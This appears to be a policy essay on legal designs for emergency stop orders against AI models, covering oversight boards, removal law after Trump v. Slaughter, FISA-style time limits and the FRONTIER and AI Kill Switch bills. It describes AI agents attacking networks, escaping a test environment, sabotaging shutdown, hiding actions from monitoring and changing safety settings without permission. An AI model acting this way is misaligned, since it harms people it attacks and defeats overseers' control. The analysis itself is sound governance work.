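Ackerman accepts that governments need emergency powers and tries to stop them from becoming permanent. Under what he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator", the legislature must approve each extension by a larger majority than the last:

| Period | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or first two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | None; the executive acts alone |
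| Next two or three months | Simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Each later period | 80% |

After roughly six to eight months, 21 of 100 senators could end an emergency by withholding their votes. Ackerman expects a president who foresees this to use the power more cautiously from the start. The majority party would also find it hard to campaign as the country's saviour, since the emergency would depend on the minority's votes. To deal with secrecy, Ackerman would make the executive share intelligence with committees on which opposition parties hold most seats.

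The escalator has a weakness when applied to AI. Ackerman designed it for occasional attacks, and conceded that no legal structure would help if attacks came too often. A president could let an order on one model lapse and issue a new order on its successor, restarting the schedule at the first week. Congress could provide that a second order about the same danger continues the first, but someone would have to decide whether the danger is the same.

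The law professor Oren Gross would keep emergency powers out of the law altogether. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes that officials who believe it necessary should break the law openly, admit it, and hope that the public, the legislature or the courts will approve afterwards. The uncertainty of approval should make them hesitate. He prefers this because emergency measures tend to become part of ordinary law, while an admitted violation leaves the rule intact. Truman came close to this when he reported the steel seizure to Congress the next morning, but he said it was lawful.

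Ackerman replies that public lawlessness may escalate, since officials who present it as a virtue have a reason to stir up more panic. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus makes a simpler objection in *Legality in a time of emergency*. He predicts that officials will come to expect, correctly, a law forgiving them, which would remove the uncertainty that Gross relies on. With AI, a president who illegally halted a frightening model would probably be popular the next morning, so Congress would find it hard to refuse to forgive the president.

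Dyzenhaus also criticizes Ackerman for giving judges a small role because they have failed in past crises, yet counting on them to object if the executive ignores the escalator. Dyzenhaus would instead have legislatures write statutes that judges can enforce in substance. He is especially wary of situations he calls grey holes, where some legal limits exist but are so weak that the government can do as it likes. He thinks these are worse than having no law, because they make arbitrary power look legal. One example would be a court that read only the government's summary of a model test and asked only whether the president had some basis for acting.

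Dyzenhaus is right about grey holes, but his remedy needs judges who will examine the evidence closely, and *Korematsu* is a reason to doubt that they will. Judges have an easier task under Ackerman's escalator, because the order lapses if nobody acts and they have to enforce a date and a vote count instead of assessing a threat.

### What defenders of the executive get right

A president who is feuding with an AI company may still be right that its agent is attacking hospitals. A bad motive is a good reason to check the claim, but it does not make the claim false. An order can also be unlawful even when the president sincerely believes there is an emergency. Jackson warned judges not to confuse a power's validity with the cause it serves, and Truman lost although he believed that a steel strike would endanger national defence.

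A rule can also be too strict. Ackerman argues that if respecting civil liberties paralyzes the government, serious politicians will sacrifice those liberties and be applauded for it. If a law required a board to give ten days' notice before any action against a rampaging AI agent, a president would break it on the first day, and the public would approve. The next president would then have a precedent for ignoring the board with less justification.

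Posner and Vermeule (2003) give the broadest reply in *Accommodating Emergencies*, where they argue against the "ratchet" theory that executive power rises in each emergency and never falls all the way back. They say the theory doesn't explain why power could rise but not fall, and that it assumes people irrationally agree to changes they will regret. They attribute the long growth of executive power more to technology and demography than to repeated crises, note that individual rights have grown as well, and doubt that a ratchet would necessarily be bad. Vermeule (2008) grants that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

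In City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, the legal scholar Michael McConnell describes an era of executive power that began on September 11 and has expanded since. Ackerman wrote in 2004 that experience under the National Emergencies Act, a 1976 law meant to restrain emergency declarations, showed the need for radical revision. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) was still urging Congress in November to start enacting constraints.

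Posner and Vermeule have a good case against the sweeping theory that power only ever grows. The argument about AI needs a narrower claim, that one particular power will outlast the danger that justified it. A power lasts when ending it takes a new law that the president can veto. Legislators can prevent this by writing the statute so that every order expires unless somebody votes to extend it.

Posner and Vermeule argue in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that democracy is no more likely to fail in emergencies than in normal times, and that courts are worse placed to correct its failures during emergencies. This is a fair reason for a judge not to second-guess the government on whether a model is dangerous, but a weaker reason not to ask whether it treated two similar companies alike.

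### Four tests for pretext

An outsider can learn a lot about an emergency order without settling the technical claim behind it.

**Did similar companies get the same treatment?** If the stated danger is that a model can break into protected networks, every company with an equally capable model should receive the same order. Issuing a stop order or an override to only one of them suggests punishment or favouritism. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the theft of only that company's model weights, but the official should be able to name it.

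Publishing the reasons for an emergency order makes pretext easier to detect, because people can compare them with later explanations. If the government first cites a cyberattack and a month later cites the race with a rival, the change is evidence of pretext. General language about national security is too vague for this comparison, so the reasons need to include a claim that could turn out false, such as what the model did in a particular test. Where publication would help an attacker, the government can give a court dated reasons under seal and release them later. The government never published the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

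**Does the order have a fixed end?** An order that lasts "until the company repairs the flaw, and for at most 14 days" has one, whereas an order that lasts "until the threat has passed" does not. Renewing an order should require new evidence, because otherwise it could be extended indefinitely. An override that lets a company publish a model's weights always fails this test, because publication cannot be undone.

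One way to check whether an emergency action matches the stated danger is to ask what the official would have ordered if that danger were the only concern. An order to secure the servers fits the theft of a model's weights, but an order cancelling the company's unrelated government contracts does not. During a cyberattack, it fits to give a blocked model to vetted defenders but not to release it to every customer. An order that leaves the stated danger untouched is also suspicious. Officials acting at night may only be able to issue a broad order, so it matters whether they narrow it once they can.

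An order issued in good faith may fail several of these tests on its first day, but failing them after a week is much harder to excuse. A clever official could also pass all four with a false story. Even so, the tests would limit what the official gained, because the order would have to burden allies as much as enemies, do no more than the supposed danger required, and end on a set date.

The official who issued an emergency order should not also apply the limits on it. Jackson concluded that a free government can safely have emergency powers only if someone other than the executive controls them. A judge can check dates, reasons and equal treatment largely from documents. Judging whether an order fits the danger, or whether two models are alike, takes people who understand the models and can run their own tests. Courts do not usually employ such people, but an oversight board could.

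## The case for giving the oversight board its own emergency powers

A board that understands AI models well enough to review an emergency order could also issue one, if a legislature gave it fast emergency procedures in advance. Its members would have less to gain than a president from declaring an emergency, since they don't run an AI project or run for election.

US financial regulators already have such procedures. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, normally decides by a vote of its commissioners. Its duty officer rule, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a single commissioner use almost all of the Commission's powers when a matter is too urgent to wait for a meeting.

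### Designing the power

The statute would first have to define when the emergency power applies, precisely enough that a court could find the board had misapplied it. "A model is running on computers whose owners have not agreed to it" would work as a trigger, while "a model threatens public safety" is too vague. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends fixing "tripwire capabilities" in advance, meaning abilities so dangerous that work must stop until there are safeguards, such as the ability to guide an amateur through every step of making and using a biological weapon. But tests for such abilities are expensive and immature, and no list will include every danger. The statute could add a general clause for unforeseen threats and make it harder to use, for instance by requiring a second member's agreement.

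A duty officer would make the first decision. At the SEC the job rotates weekly, where feasible, among the commissioners other than the chair. The officer considers a staff recommendation before acting and reports the decision to the Commission's secretary at once. The officer can suspend trading in a company's shares, for example, but cannot make general rules. The SEC's rules on public meetings do not apply, even if the officer telephones other commissioners for advice. An AI board would also need engineers on call day and night, because without them the duty officer would have to rely on a summary. It could also hold drills, as the State Department does with exercises that aim to deliver CRITIC warnings in under ten minutes.

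Some orders are too drastic to leave to one person but too urgent to wait for the whole board. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has rules for such cases. Some emergency loans normally need five votes on its Board of Governors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit*, if fewer than five governors are available, as few as two can approve a loan, but they must be unanimous. A rule in the eCFR's *Functions delegated to Board members or staff* lets three governors chosen by the chair act unanimously on other urgent matters when there is no quorum, though not on monetary policy or general rules. Requiring unanimity partly makes up for the small number of voters because any member can block a hasty order, though the same power can be used to block a necessary one.

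The statute should also list the orders the board may give, because a board that can only shut a model down completely will either hesitate or do too much. Perez points out that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and recommends emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure layer, the computers and networks the agent runs on. None of the forty governance instruments in Perez's survey gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart. An AI board's list might look like this, with invented time limits:

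| Order | Who can issue it | How long it lasts without ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs and admit the board's engineers | Duty officer | 7 days |
| Cut off one agent, user or method of access | Duty officer | 48 hours |
| Make a cloud company isolate particular servers | Duty officer and a second member | 48 hours |
| Suspend a whole model or halt a training run | Three members, unanimously | 48 hours |
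| Release a blocked model to named users | Full board, by a supermajority | No effect until the vote |

The last row keeps override orders away from the duty officer, because one member should not be able to undo the others' vote overnight.

Provisional orders should lapse quickly so that members have to meet during the incident. Regulators differ on what happens if the members do nothing. An SEC duty officer's decision counts as the Commission's own until the Commission directs otherwise. The full Commission has to take it up as soon as practicable, and any one commissioner can force a review, but the decision has no expiry date. The president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, can act alone in urgent cases, but the measure becomes void unless the full authority ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within thirty days. The president used this power against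 ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, and the authority ratified the order on April 8, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Italian default suits AI stop orders better because an order lapses if nobody defends it.

The Italian case also supports publishing full reasons. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy because of the order, but the law firm Reed Smith complained that the published text contained little detail or reasoning. Later in April, the Garante's *ChatGPT* announcement set out what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to have the order suspended. An AI board should publish such conditions with the order, so that the company knows what to fix or challenge.

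### Boards that people have proposed for AI

The most detailed proposal is Hastings-Woodhouse's, for a state-run project to build human-level AI. Work on a model would have to pass checkpoints before and after the main training, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to more data or systems. At each checkpoint, the technical teams must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that going ahead is safe. The board has to approve it by a supermajority, and if the teams cannot make the case, the project does not proceed.

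The board in this design never needs to be fast, because the staff can halt a training run themselves, as a worker at a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line. The president could not halt a run any faster than the staff. For security, the data centre would have no connection to outside networks, so the president's order would have to go through the person on site who holds the pause authority.

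Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, but admits that no bright line separates the two. An official who wants to override the board will say that the emergency is strategic, for example that a rival is about to attack, and so outside the board's competence. The statute would have to settle in advance whether a strategic emergency can ever restart a system that the board has halted as unsafe. If it can, the board's binding authority is weakest when the pressure to take risks is greatest.

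*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* is a draft treaty that would let the head of its technical body immediately change the limits on computing power or restricted research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last thirty days and then need the approval of an Executive Council of states, each with a veto. This would make it very hard for an emergency measure to become permanent, but it would also let a single government that wanted to keep building end a measure that was still needed.

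### A recommendation that unlocks executive power

Article 36 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, give orders to the largest platforms and search engines in a crisis, but only if a board recommends it. The Commission can require a company to assess whether its service contributes to the threat, take measures against it, and report back (text in Hannes Snellman, *Art. 36 DSA*). The company chooses the specific measures. An order lasts at most three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more only if the board recommends that too. The Commission must publish its decision and report to the board at least monthly.

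The Commission sought this power after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to the DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach*, 38 civil society organisations protested in April 2022 that the draft let the Commission declare an emergency on its own and set no time limit. The final law requires the board's recommendation and includes the three-month limit. The board is made up of national regulators and decides by simple majority, with one vote per member state. The DSA Observatory still objects to the definition of a crisis, which covers any "serious threat" to public security or public health arising from extraordinary circumstances and could include threats that have not yet occurred.

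For AI, a rule like this would restrain an executive that was too eager to act. It would not help with a reluctant one, because the Commission is free to ignore a recommendation. It could also be slow, since Article 36 sets no deadline for the board. A version for AI could let the executive issue a two-day order on the duty officer's recommendation and require the full board's recommendation to extend it. The executive would provide the agencies and enforcement power, and the board would decide whether the emergency was real. However, Hamilton's complaint about councils would apply, because if nobody acted, each body could blame the other.

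### An invented emergency, from first report to full vote

Suppose an AI oversight board has seven seats, six of them filled, and a quorum of four. It normally gives a week's notice of meetings, but it has the emergency powers in the table above.

At 8 p.m. on a Friday, a cloud company calls the board's emergency line. An AI agent running on servers rented with a stolen credit card is trying passwords on a hospital group's network. Twenty minutes later, the duty officer is on a call with two of the board's engineers and the developer's night staff. The developer thinks this is an authorised security test, but the engineers ask for the contract and find that it covers a different hospital group.

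At 9:30 p.m. the duty officer reaches a second member, who agrees that the facts meet the trigger. Their orders require the developer to cut off the agent's access to the model, and the cloud company to isolate the servers and keep their logs. The developer's other customers notice no change. The duty officer sends the orders and a page of reasons to all the members, the developer and the White House.

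At 1 a.m. a second cloud company reports the same traffic. The duty officer now wants to suspend the whole model, which requires three members to agree. One member objects because some hospitals use the model to sort emergency patients, and asks whether isolating the second group of servers would be enough. The engineers think it would, so the duty officer and the second member order the isolation at 2 a.m.

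On Saturday the developer traces the agent to a contractor who had copied a client's testing tools. The board publishes a short statement, and its engineers spend the night checking the developer's findings. At 6 p.m. on Sunday, 46 hours after the first report, all six members meet by video. They vote five to one to keep the servers isolated for another 14 days, and publish the votes, the dissent and the conditions for lifting the orders.

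The first order took ninety minutes. With the invented figures used earlier for an attack on payment systems, that delay has an expected cost of $3 million, compared with $10 million for the added risk of error when an official acts without the board. This comparison somewhat overstates the board's advantage, because a duty officer working at night makes mistakes too. But the other members prevented one at 1 a.m. by talking the duty officer out of suspending a model that hospitals were using.

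Now suppose the president is friendly with the developer and does not want the incident to become a scandal. On Saturday morning the president dismisses three of the six members by email. The remaining three are one short of a quorum, so the board cannot vote on Sunday, and all the isolation orders lapse by early Monday. The president has not overruled the board or declared any emergency.

### Slaughter and Cook

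Until June 2026, Congress could have tried to prevent those dismissals by letting the president remove members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld that limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these failings, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

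On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so officials who use it act on the president's behalf and the president must be able to remove them at will. He relied partly on Hamilton's essay against plural executives. In his view, the FTC plainly used executive power because it made binding rules, enforced them against companies through its own orders, and sued in the government's name.

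An AI board that orders a company to stop running a model would be doing something very similar. The decision covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar removal protections at dozens of other boards as now on "precarious legal footing". The protections of a board overseeing a state-run project would probably be no more secure, since it would be giving orders to the president's own subordinates.

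The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to leave the Federal Reserve's protection in place. The president had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Roberts, again writing for the majority, relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept largely independent of the president. The Court also held that a governor must receive notice and a chance to respond before removal, and that judges can keep a governor in office while a lawsuit continues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Court did not decide whether the president had good cause to remove Cook. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

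Hastings-Woodhouse published the design for an AI board in September 2025, before either decision, and modeled it on the boards that oversee nuclear power and nuclear weapons sites. Congress could still create such a board, but the president could probably dismiss its members at will. A president might influence the board without dismissing anyone, because a duty officer who knows they could be fired for a late-night order may wait for more evidence.

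Legislation meant to strengthen the board could therefore strengthen the president instead. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, warned that Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take back powers it had given to agencies it thought were independent. When Congress writes the list of orders, it should assume that a president will one day control the people who issue them.

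The Cyber Safety Review Board had still less protection. It was created in 2022 to investigate major computer intrusions, on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Its 2024 report on a breach of Microsoft's email service was well regarded. But the board rested on an executive order instead of a statute, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against US telephone companies. A statute would have preserved the board's seats, duties and budget even if the president had replaced its members, which is most of what a statute can guarantee after *Slaughter*.

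### Can a board be protected from dismissal?

Congress could try to give an AI board the Federal Reserve's status, but the Court based the Federal Reserve's exception on history, and AI has no equivalent of the early national banks. The Court rejected Slaughter's other examples of early government boards because the president could remove their members too. The exception's limits are also unclear. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the justices left open how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors are protected from removal, and Semafor reported that the Court declined to define what counts as cause for removal.

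A right to notice and a hearing would nevertheless be very useful in a fast crisis, because it would stop the president from removing a member between Friday night and Sunday evening, even for a good reason. The right would have to hold without a lawsuit, since in Cook's case the first court order protecting her came fifteen days after the president's letter. Congress could give AI board members this right without limiting the reasons for dismissal, but nobody knows whether the Court would accept even a short delay in removal.

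A board that only advises has better legal prospects than one that can give orders. *Slaughter* distinguishes executive power from work of an "investigative and informative nature", which Congress may be able to assign to people the president cannot freely dismiss. *Who Can Say No? (2026)* goes further and proposes a private body, perhaps registered in Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands. The body would judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems, and publish an emergency statement whenever someone stops a system or reports an incident. It would dissolve after two years if no laboratory or fund had taken part.

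An adviser can be quick and candid, and a public warning may be enough if the developer cares about its reputation or its customers can switch to another model. A warning is not enough if the developer disputes the danger, or if the agent is running on the servers of a company unfamiliar with the board. Advice could have legal force under an arrangement like Article 36, in which the executive needs a recommendation before it can act. In the United States, though, the government would probably argue that people who can block an executive order share in executive power, so the president must be able to remove them.

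A judge would be harder to remove than a board member, since federal judges serve for life. A statute could require a judge to approve each provisional order within days, as some draft bills do for orders by the executive. That would protect companies from bad stop orders even if the president fired the board. But a judge can only rule on requests, and *Slaughter* treats the decision to go to court on the government's behalf as executive power. If the president wants a dangerous system to keep running, he can dismiss the board members who would ask the judge to stop it. Congress could let others ask too, such as a state government or a hospital under attack, though they may lack the evidence. The Court also left open whether members of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court can keep their protections against removal. An AI tribunal that only approved or refused other people's requests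 might therefore be allowed similar protections, and unlike an ordinary court it could employ engineers.

Another approach is to make dismissing board members less useful to a president. If every executive emergency order lapses unless the board ratifies it, a president who dismisses enough members to break the quorum cannot extend the order. A blocked model should likewise stay blocked until the board votes to release it, so that a president who wants to override the block needs a working board.

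The same rule has the opposite effect on the board's own stop orders. If they lapse when the board cannot meet, as in the invented case, a president can let a company resume work by dismissing three members. If they continue until the board lifts them, a president who dislikes the company can dismiss the same three members and keep it shut down indefinitely. The best default is probably to send the decision to a judge whenever the board loses its quorum, and to keep the order in force for a few days until the judge rules.

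Congress could also lower the quorum. When fewer than five governors are in office, the Federal Reserve Act, in the copy on CustomsMobile, lets those remaining take actions that normally need five votes, if they are unanimous. Under this rule, the three members left on Saturday could have voted on Sunday. The rule protects against empty seats and slow appointments, but a president who had already dismissed three members could dismiss a fourth, and eventually two loyal members could exercise all the board's powers. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing the smaller group to issue or renew stop orders but not to release anything.

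The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority, so that a party-balanced board could act only with a vote from the minority party. The Service concedes that this would slow the board down, and its effectiveness depends on how Congress words the rule. Requiring five votes gives the president a reason to keep the minority members, but if the rule requires two-thirds of those in office, the president can dismiss them and go ahead without them.

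### Capture, leaks and blame

A board can be captured even if nobody threatens it. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build the models, or hope to work for them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent safety organisations, but notes that people disagree about what counts as expertise in AI risk. Rotating the duty officer makes capture harder, because a company would need influence over several members. But if the rota is predictable, a company could report an incident during a friendly member's week. The SEC's rule that any one commissioner can force a review is a good defence, provided the other members learn of every decision at once, including decisions not to act.

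A board also adds people who could leak information. In the invented case, six members and several engineers knew about the intrusion before the public did, and an attacker who heard it had been detected could have moved to other servers. Keeping the details from most members until the servers are isolated would reduce this risk, but it conflicts with telling every member at once. One solution is to tell the other members immediately that an order exists and give them the evidence a few hours later.

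The most serious of these weaknesses may be a wish to avoid blame. A duty officer who suspends a harmless model will face an angry company and perhaps dismissal, while one who waits for the full board can say, usually truthfully, that the evidence was incomplete. Meanwhile the agent does its damage, and responsibility for the delay is divided among seven people. The statute could require a signed decision within, say, two hours of any report that appears to meet the trigger, and require the board to publish it later even if the decision was to do nothing, so that a named person is accountable for waiting. This might make some members too quick to issue orders, but the narrow orders at the top of the list do little harm if they prove unnecessary.

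## The case for a time-limited executive order set by statute

A president who can dismiss board members overnight can disable even a well-designed board. Some legislators and advocates would therefore leave the first decision with the executive and focus on limiting the order. A named official could stop a model immediately but would have to give written reasons, and the order would end on a fixed date unless it survived a review.

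Supporters of this approach accept both that somebody has to act before any review can finish and Justice Jackson's conclusion that someone other than the executive should control emergency powers. An expiry date makes the two compatible, because an official who wants to continue the order has to justify it again.

A time-limited order set by statute is also more legally secure than a strong board. An official who follows such a statute acts with Congress's authorisation, the situation in which Justice Jackson thought executive power was greatest. Even after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president cannot dismiss a federal judge who reviews an emergency order.

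The order's time limit then matters a lot. Suppose, as before, that a mistaken stop costs $4 million an hour. The mistake costs $288 million if the order lapses after 72 hours, and about $4.3 billion if it lapses after 45 days. People have proposed both limits for AI.

### The surveillance model

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. Normally the government needs an order from a special court of federal judges before it starts a wiretap. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the wiretap before the court issues an order, after reasonably determining that there is no time to get one and that the facts would justify it. The Attorney General must tell a judge straight away, and the government must apply to the court within seven days. If it does not apply, or the judge refuses, the surveillance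 must stop. The government generally cannot use the results as evidence, or use what it learned about Americans, unless the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance before a judge approves it, but must have the facts a judge would require. The surveillance ends unless someone acts to continue it.

An AI statute can copy both features, but it is harder to reproduce FISA's penalty for a refused application, which gives officials a reason to be careful because the government loses the use of what it collected. If a judge finds a shutdown order baseless, the developer has still lost income and the official has lost nothing. Congress could make the government compensate the company, though neither of the House bills discussed below does so. Court review is easier for AI in one respect, because the company knows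 its model is offline and can contest the order. The target of a wiretap doesn't know about it, so the judge normally hears only from the government.

FISA also shows that short deadlines can be lengthened. The government originally had 24 hours to apply to the court. Congress extended this to 72 hours in December 2001 and to seven days in 2008. It did so openly and by ordinary votes, but a short limit in an AI statute could be extended in the same way after the first frightening incident.

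### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for such an order on AI is Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The order could be limited to certain users, uses or means of access, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing.

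The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means possible harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one of three kinds of model behaviour. The first is giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so the Secretary could probably not use Section 8 against a federal project.

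The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which requires the risk to be near but not the harm itself. A model that might help someone build a weapon next year arguably poses a risk today. On that reading, the Secretary could use emergency powers even when there was plenty of time for ordinary procedures. Congress could close this loophole by requiring that the harm be likely to happen, or become permanent, before those procedures could finish.

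The Secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem and state its case, unless the Secretary determines in writing that there is no time. A final order requires a full finding that states its factual basis. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, its staff must apply them and attach the result. Every order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, any repair that would remove the danger, and the conditions for lifting the order.

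The timetable looks like this if both sides use all the time they have:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
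| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the company all the information behind it. This protects the company, because it can find a misread test and point it out. But the Secretary can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore shut down a model, let the order lapse on day 45, and never have to defend it in court except against such a claim. The bill prevents indefinite renewal by forbidding a second provisional order against the same activity on the same facts. But 45 days may be long enough for an official who wants to punish a company or delay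 a launch. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models lasted less than 45 days.

The public might not see the reasons either. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions, but need not publish provisional orders. During the first 45 days, only the company and the committees are sure to know what the government has alleged.

After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The court can strike down the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, judges ask whether the official reasoned sensibly from the evidence, but do not decide the technical question themselves. If they applied the test loosely, their review could become one of Dyzenhaus's grey holes.

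The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. A final order and three renewals would keep a model offline for more than a year. Ackerman's escalator would require more votes for each extension than for the last. Under Section 8, the same official makes every finding, and the only outside check is the company's right to challenge each renewal in court.

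The rules for ending an order early are better. The Secretary must lift it, in whole or in part, once the company meets the stated conditions or the danger has passed, and must answer within 14 days if a company asks for it to be lifted.

### Other ways to set the limits

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a different bill in the U.S. House, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a response in proportion to an incident, up to a full shutdown. A company that disobeyed could have to pay $20 million a day.

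*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one way, because a "covered incident" must already have happened. Unintended behaviour counts if it has killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. But the text is also much broader, because some covered incidents require no harm. These include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. An agent would qualify if it changed a safety setting without permission in order to finish an ordinary task. The Secretary could therefore act early against a system that disobeyed without hurting anyone, but might have to wait for deaths before acting against one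 that followed its instructions with terrible results.

The bill's exceptions could also delay the response to an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July combined an existing OpenAI model with an unreleased one, and that the attack happened during an internal evaluation. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts incidents within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and applies to technology that a company offers to others. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the incident was part of a test and that the bill didn't cover the unreleased model. The government could have answered that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left, but officials would have had to argue this while the agent was still loose.

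An order under this bill has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days counts as a refusal. But the company could reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, because it can petition the federal appeals court in Washington at any time in the first 60 days.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. The company later circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court and prove its case before it could block a model. The bill's size thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, and the risk must come from a biological weapon,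 a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft bill makes it very hard to stop a dangerous model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

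The draft's defenders can argue that requiring officials to persuade a judge first stops them from closing a company arbitrarily, and Anthropic had recently lost two models to a sudden order. This is a good argument when a danger develops slowly but a poor one when it develops fast, because the department would have to assemble a detailed case before anything happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators who found an imminent risk would have up to 72 hours just to report it. With the invented figures for an attack on payment systems, waiting for a decision is better than acting first only if the decision takes less than five hours. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, but that would not speed up the court procedure.

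The proposal closest to FISA is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The statute would specify which officeholders can issue an emergency order. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then continue while the court decided, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a further fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

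The blueprint addresses the FRONTIER Act's largest gap, because an order that lasts more than three days must go before a judge even if the company does nothing. Its weakness is the last deadline, since a slow court could allow a dangerous model to come back online. A better rule might let the judge briefly extend the order while examining the evidence, with a limit on the number of extensions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in November that would let the government block risky training. He would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period would be a standing rule rather than an emergency measure, so nobody would have to declare a crisis, and there would be no claim of danger to exaggerate. It would reduce the number of emergencies but wouldn't help much once an agent was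 loose.

The European Union already has a power to take models off the market, although it did not design it for emergencies. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which the Commission may then evaluate. The power is broad, but the Commission may begin with a dialogue in which the company offers its own remedies, a process better suited to a model with poor safeguards than to an attack in progress. Article 93 also sets no end date for restrictions.

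| Proposal or law | Who decides | Finding needed | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | The Secretary, then a federal district court after the final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | No limit | The Secretary; a federal appeals court |
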